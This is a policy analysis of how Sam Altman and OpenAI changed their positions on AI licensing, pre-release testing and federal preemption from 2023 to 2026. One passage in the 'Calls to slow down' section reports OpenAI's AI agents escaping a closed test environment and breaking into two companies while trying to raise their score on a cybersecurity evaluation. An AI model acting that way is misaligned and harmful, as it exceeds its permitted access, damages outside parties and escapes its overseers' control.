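Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. Altman replied that OpenAI "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use" of AI, which does not answer the question. He was direct about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, saying that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them and had published a progress report in February. In May 2025, then, the company was willing to reaffirm an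 international pledge by name but unwilling to do the same for one associated with Trump's predecessor, though this does not show that it had abandoned the Biden commitments.

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman of a prediction that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. He asked what should be done to prevent this, whether such persuasion should be banned, and what OpenAI was doing about it. Altman spoke of the freedom to learn and create, of "robust guardrails", and of models that OpenAI designs not to "have an agenda". He did not say whether the government should do anything. At the 2023 hearing, which Wicker did not mention, Altman had told Ossoff that the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs was one capability that might subject a model to licensing.

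### How far Altman reversed himself

Marcus (2025), who had vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023, wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Altman had returned to the Senate "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn". He added that he probably should not have believed Altman the first time. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman had said little about safety compared with 2023, when he had brought it up dozens of times.

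Marcus overstated Altman's reversal. Altman rejected self-regulation when Schatz asked about it, and he wanted a federal framework, though a thin one. But the charge that he reversed himself on licensing is serious. A licence is a form of prior approval, and his 2023 proposal would also have required models to pass safety tests before deployment. If requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, then so would Altman's own proposal have been.

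The word "disastrous" does not by itself prove that Altman had changed his mind, because Cruz asked about something narrower, a heavy-handed process in the style of the EU. The licence Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 was supposed to cover only a few leading developers and leave start-ups alone. A person could want the government to approve the few most dangerous systems and still fear a general approval regime. Altman seems to have held both views that month, when he also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act.

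Altman's omissions are better evidence that he had moved away from licensing. If he still wanted a narrow licence, he could easily have agreed with Cruz about the EU but made an exception for the most dangerous models. He could also have raised licensing when Schatz asked about self-regulation, Sullivan asked what the government should do, or Wicker asked about persuasion. He never did, nor did he ask for mandatory testing without a licence. By May 2025 he had evidently dropped the 2023 proposal, but he had not said that it was a mistake.

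No senator asked Altman during the oral session about his 2023 recommendation to license AI. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing, did not sit on the Commerce Committee. Schatz cited the 2023 testimony in his written questions, but only to ask about OpenAI's corporate structure. Altman mentioned his earlier visit in his opening remarks, recalling that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" at the time.

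## What Altman and OpenAI did next, and what explains the change

Altman explained the change to Schatz at the hearing. He said that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He didn't say what had led him to this view.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, observed that the Senate had discussed how to rein AI in under Biden and how to build it out under Trump, and asked what had changed. Zvi, who quoted Wildeford, guessed that Altman was "just doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". That guess combines two possible motives, adapting to a new government and protecting OpenAI's business and its lead over Chinese competitors. Altman would have had the second motive under any president. He may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, since he rejected self-regulation and asked for a federal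 framework.

These explanations predict different behavior. If Altman had come to fear overreach, he should have opposed government approval whoever was in power, and softened his opposition only if the dangers grew. If he was adapting to Trump, his position should have moved when Washington's did, and he should have avoided asking for anything Trump publicly rejected. If his motive was commercial, he should have accepted rules that placed little burden on OpenAI and resisted any that could delay a release. And if his views had hardly changed, he should have supported binding federal rules for the most capable models as soon as there was a chance of getting them.

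### The rest of 2025

The House passed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, as part of Trump's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Altman had never endorsed the ban by name, so its removal was not clearly a defeat for him. But someone who mainly wanted a national framework had a good reason to object to a ban without one, and Altman had not objected when Cruz asked.

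Trump's AI Action Plan followed on July 23 and gave OpenAI much of what it had requested in March. The plan called for faster permits for data centres and more use of AI by federal agencies. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It did not override state laws or settle the copyright question, but it directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money.

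Altman's position on chip exports shifted with the administration's. In March, OpenAI had asked to loosen Biden's diffusion rule rather than scrap it. By the May hearing, the administration had decided to drop the rule. Altman told Cruz he was glad, in Zvi's paraphrase, though he still wanted some constraints. He may have been adapting to Trump, but commercial interests explain the shift just as well, because OpenAI was about to announce a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.

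California then passed the kind of law from which OpenAI had proposed an exemption. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, on September 29. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require a licence or approval before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, describes it as a law that OpenAI "originally opposed". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI was at best a late supporter. In August 2025, Lehane had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. That would have let OpenAI meet California's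 requirements through commitments it had already made.

Four weeks after Newsom signed, Lehane (2025) sent the White House science office a new submission. Most of it concerned factories, workers and electricity, including a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. On safety, he made almost the same offer as in March, in which companies would partner with CAISI in return for liability protections. He wrote that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", and that any new ones should include safe harbours and expiry dates.

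This submission is the best evidence from 2025 that OpenAI's position had changed. Lehane had an open invitation to propose federal rules, but he asked for a voluntary scheme. Although Altman did not sign the submission, he had been chief executive throughout, and the company had now made the same offer twice.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal funds. The order matched OpenAI's wish for fewer state rules, but it could not preempt those laws by itself.

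In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz began backing a political fund called Leading the Future. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now lists that act, a frontier AI safety law, among the laws it has supported. Brockman's political spending is also weak evidence of what Altman believes, but it gives critics a reason to doubt the company's endorsements.

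### Mandatory tests without a veto

Altman sounded more favourable to regulation in 2026. At the AI summit in Delhi in February, he said the world urgently needed safeguards and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. He later developed the idea in the *Financial Times*, where, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to markets and frontier models to enforce compliance. A certificate required for market access would work much like a licence, although an international forum is a more distant prospect than a federal agency.

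The administration's approach was changing too. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this shocked officials into acting as gatekeepers. In early June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, for cybersecurity evaluations led by the National Security Agency (NSA). Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

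OpenAI asked for more than that in the same week. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then publish the findings with its response. OpenAI also supported annual independent audits, incident reporting and enforceable penalties for companies that broke the rules. It had asked for liability protections in October, but it now opposed "blanket safe harbors".

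The exception was the decision to release a model, which would stay with the developer. CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Consider again a developer whose model can help create a novel biological agent. Under the voluntary exchange of March 2025, the developer could have skipped the federal test or hidden the result. Under the June proposal it could do neither, but it could still release the model. In 2023, Altman had wanted such a model to pass a test before deployment.

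Altman's lobbying was also directed against the veto. According to people familiar with his message, he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch and to fund more testing and more government scientists instead (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). Lehane was less absolute in *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026). He avoided endorsing required approval but said the country had to take "these first steps" before working out "the additional pieces", which leaves room for an approval requirement later.

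Critics disagreed about the proposal's value. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique that borrows OpenAI's title, warned that Congress could override state laws long before anyone had built the federal system meant to replace them. Many of the required measurements do not exist yet, and "severe risk", on which several of the duties depend, is undefined. An understaffed CAISI would also run out of time to meet the deadline. The objection about timing seems right to me, because preemption takes effect on the day Congress chooses, while an evaluation agency takes years to build.

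Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, had the same worry about preemption but thought the document was far better than he had expected. He wasn't worried about the missing veto because, he argued, if a test result was alarming enough, the government would act with or without specific authority, and the leading companies would cooperate. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan, also liked the proposal, but because he thought it would limit government control. He expected testing by a civilian agency, mostly in the open, to keep the process from becoming a licensing regime, and thought the classified process in Trump's order might become one.

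### Government review in practice

Events soon tested both predictions. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to disable them. The department lifted the restrictions around the end of the month, after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. It opened the models to the public on July 9, after saying the government had given it the go-ahead, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

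Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, but did not say what they were. He did not call the review disastrous, and said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly.

The next review was for Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. In his interview with Axios, Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The White House did not plan to publish the framework it used. His praise is awkward because outsiders cannot check whether the process is understandable or fair, two of the three conditions Altman had set in July.

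Zvi had called the order's voluntary process "not all that voluntary" in June, and the summer's events supported him. In practice the reviews came close to prior approval but not to licensing, because the government cleared particular models rather than issuing permits to developers. A company that has watched the government force a competitor's models offline will not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The arrangement also lacks much of what could make a licence fair, such as published thresholds and a law that limits the agency.

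Altman may always have objected only to slow, heavy-handed approval of the kind Cruz described, and so found a review of a few weeks tolerable. Or he may have been unwilling to criticise officials who could delay his next product. His public comments would probably have been the same either way.

### Calls to slow down

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On July 29, he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with the White House "the need to pace" AI as models became more capable. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation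 to slow development and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after the incident.

The incident may well explain Altman's support for slowing down, but it can't explain OpenAI's renewed support for mandatory testing, which the company had proposed seven weeks before the disclosure.

On September 9, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. The Euronews headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) fairly describes the change since October 2025 but exaggerates the change since June 2026, when OpenAI had already asked for binding rules.

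Some coverage also overstated what Lehane had proposed. Stanciuc reported that Lehane wanted the law to make deployment conditional on alignment evaluations. Lehane had described this condition only as OpenAI's own practice, which it applied to Astra before using it more widely inside the company. He did write that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If those were binding, they could restrict a developer more than a release licence would, but he didn't say who would enforce them.

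Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together and asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss doing so. Altman backed him the same day. In a longer post on September 14, he welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or a waiver. He also said the company now wrote "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). This practice is similar to what he told Hawley in 2023, that models should meet safety standards before training starts, except that OpenAI assesses its own safety cases.

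Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. On September 18, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging that the public statements of support amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. Their lawyer objected to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements". The plaintiffs did not object to companies asking Congress for regulation, the part of Altman's position that Trump had rejected.

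### How well the explanations fit

Adapting to Trump explains a lot about 2025, especially Altman's silence about risk at the hearing and his change on chip exports. It explains less about 2024 and 2026. Altman was already worrying about overreach in May 2024, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that August, while Biden was still president. In September 2026, Altman and OpenAI asked for binding rules in the same week that Trump dismissed them. Adaptation could still explain OpenAI's position in 2026 if the administration was divided. Axios reported that officials privately conceded that a fully hands-off approach was untenable, so OpenAI may have been siding with one part of the government against another. That is plausible for June, when Lehane praised Trump's order as a "validation" of OpenAI's work, but less so for September.

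Competition with China does not explain the change well on its own. The Chinese threat had not receded by the summer of 2026. Axios described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as closing the gap, yet Altman now favoured slowing down. If the race had led him to reject licensing in 2025, it should have led him to reject a slowdown too.

OpenAI's wider business interests fit the evidence better. The company consistently wanted one national law and control over its own releases, and the tests it accepted in 2026 were close to what it already did voluntarily. Large companies can also afford audits and certification more easily than start-ups can, which is why critics again warned of regulatory capture. However, OpenAI limited its proposed requirements to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and Altman supported slowing down the work that OpenAI's revenue depends on. That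 could still be self-interest, since a slowdown that binds every competitor hurts the leaders less than stopping alone would. But if both opposing and supporting rules count as evidence of self-interest, the explanation is hard to test.

Altman says he learned to fear overreach. That fits his resistance to a government veto, which lasted from the 2025 hearing through his lobbying in June 2026, even as the administration became more interventionist. It doesn't fit well with his praise for the GPT-5.6 and Astra review process. That process was secret, had no published criteria, and was run by officials who had just forced a competitor's models offline, which is close to what someone afraid of overreach should fear most.

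The view that Altman changed less than reported looks stronger after 2026 than in 2025. The tests and audits OpenAI now wanted resemble two of the three proposals he gave Kennedy in 2023, and they again exempted small developers. But for most of 2025 OpenAI wanted participation to be voluntary, and neither its June blueprint nor Lehane's September post brought back the power to refuse permission, which was the point of the licence.

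I think OpenAI's interests explain what stayed constant in Altman's position, while politics and the models' growing capabilities explain how much regulation he was willing to request at a given time. We can't tell from the evidence whether he sincerely feared a government veto or simply found it bad for business, because either would have led him to lobby against it. A clearer test would be a veto that helped OpenAI at a competitor's expense. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic came close, but within weeks the government also put pressure on OpenAI over its own release.
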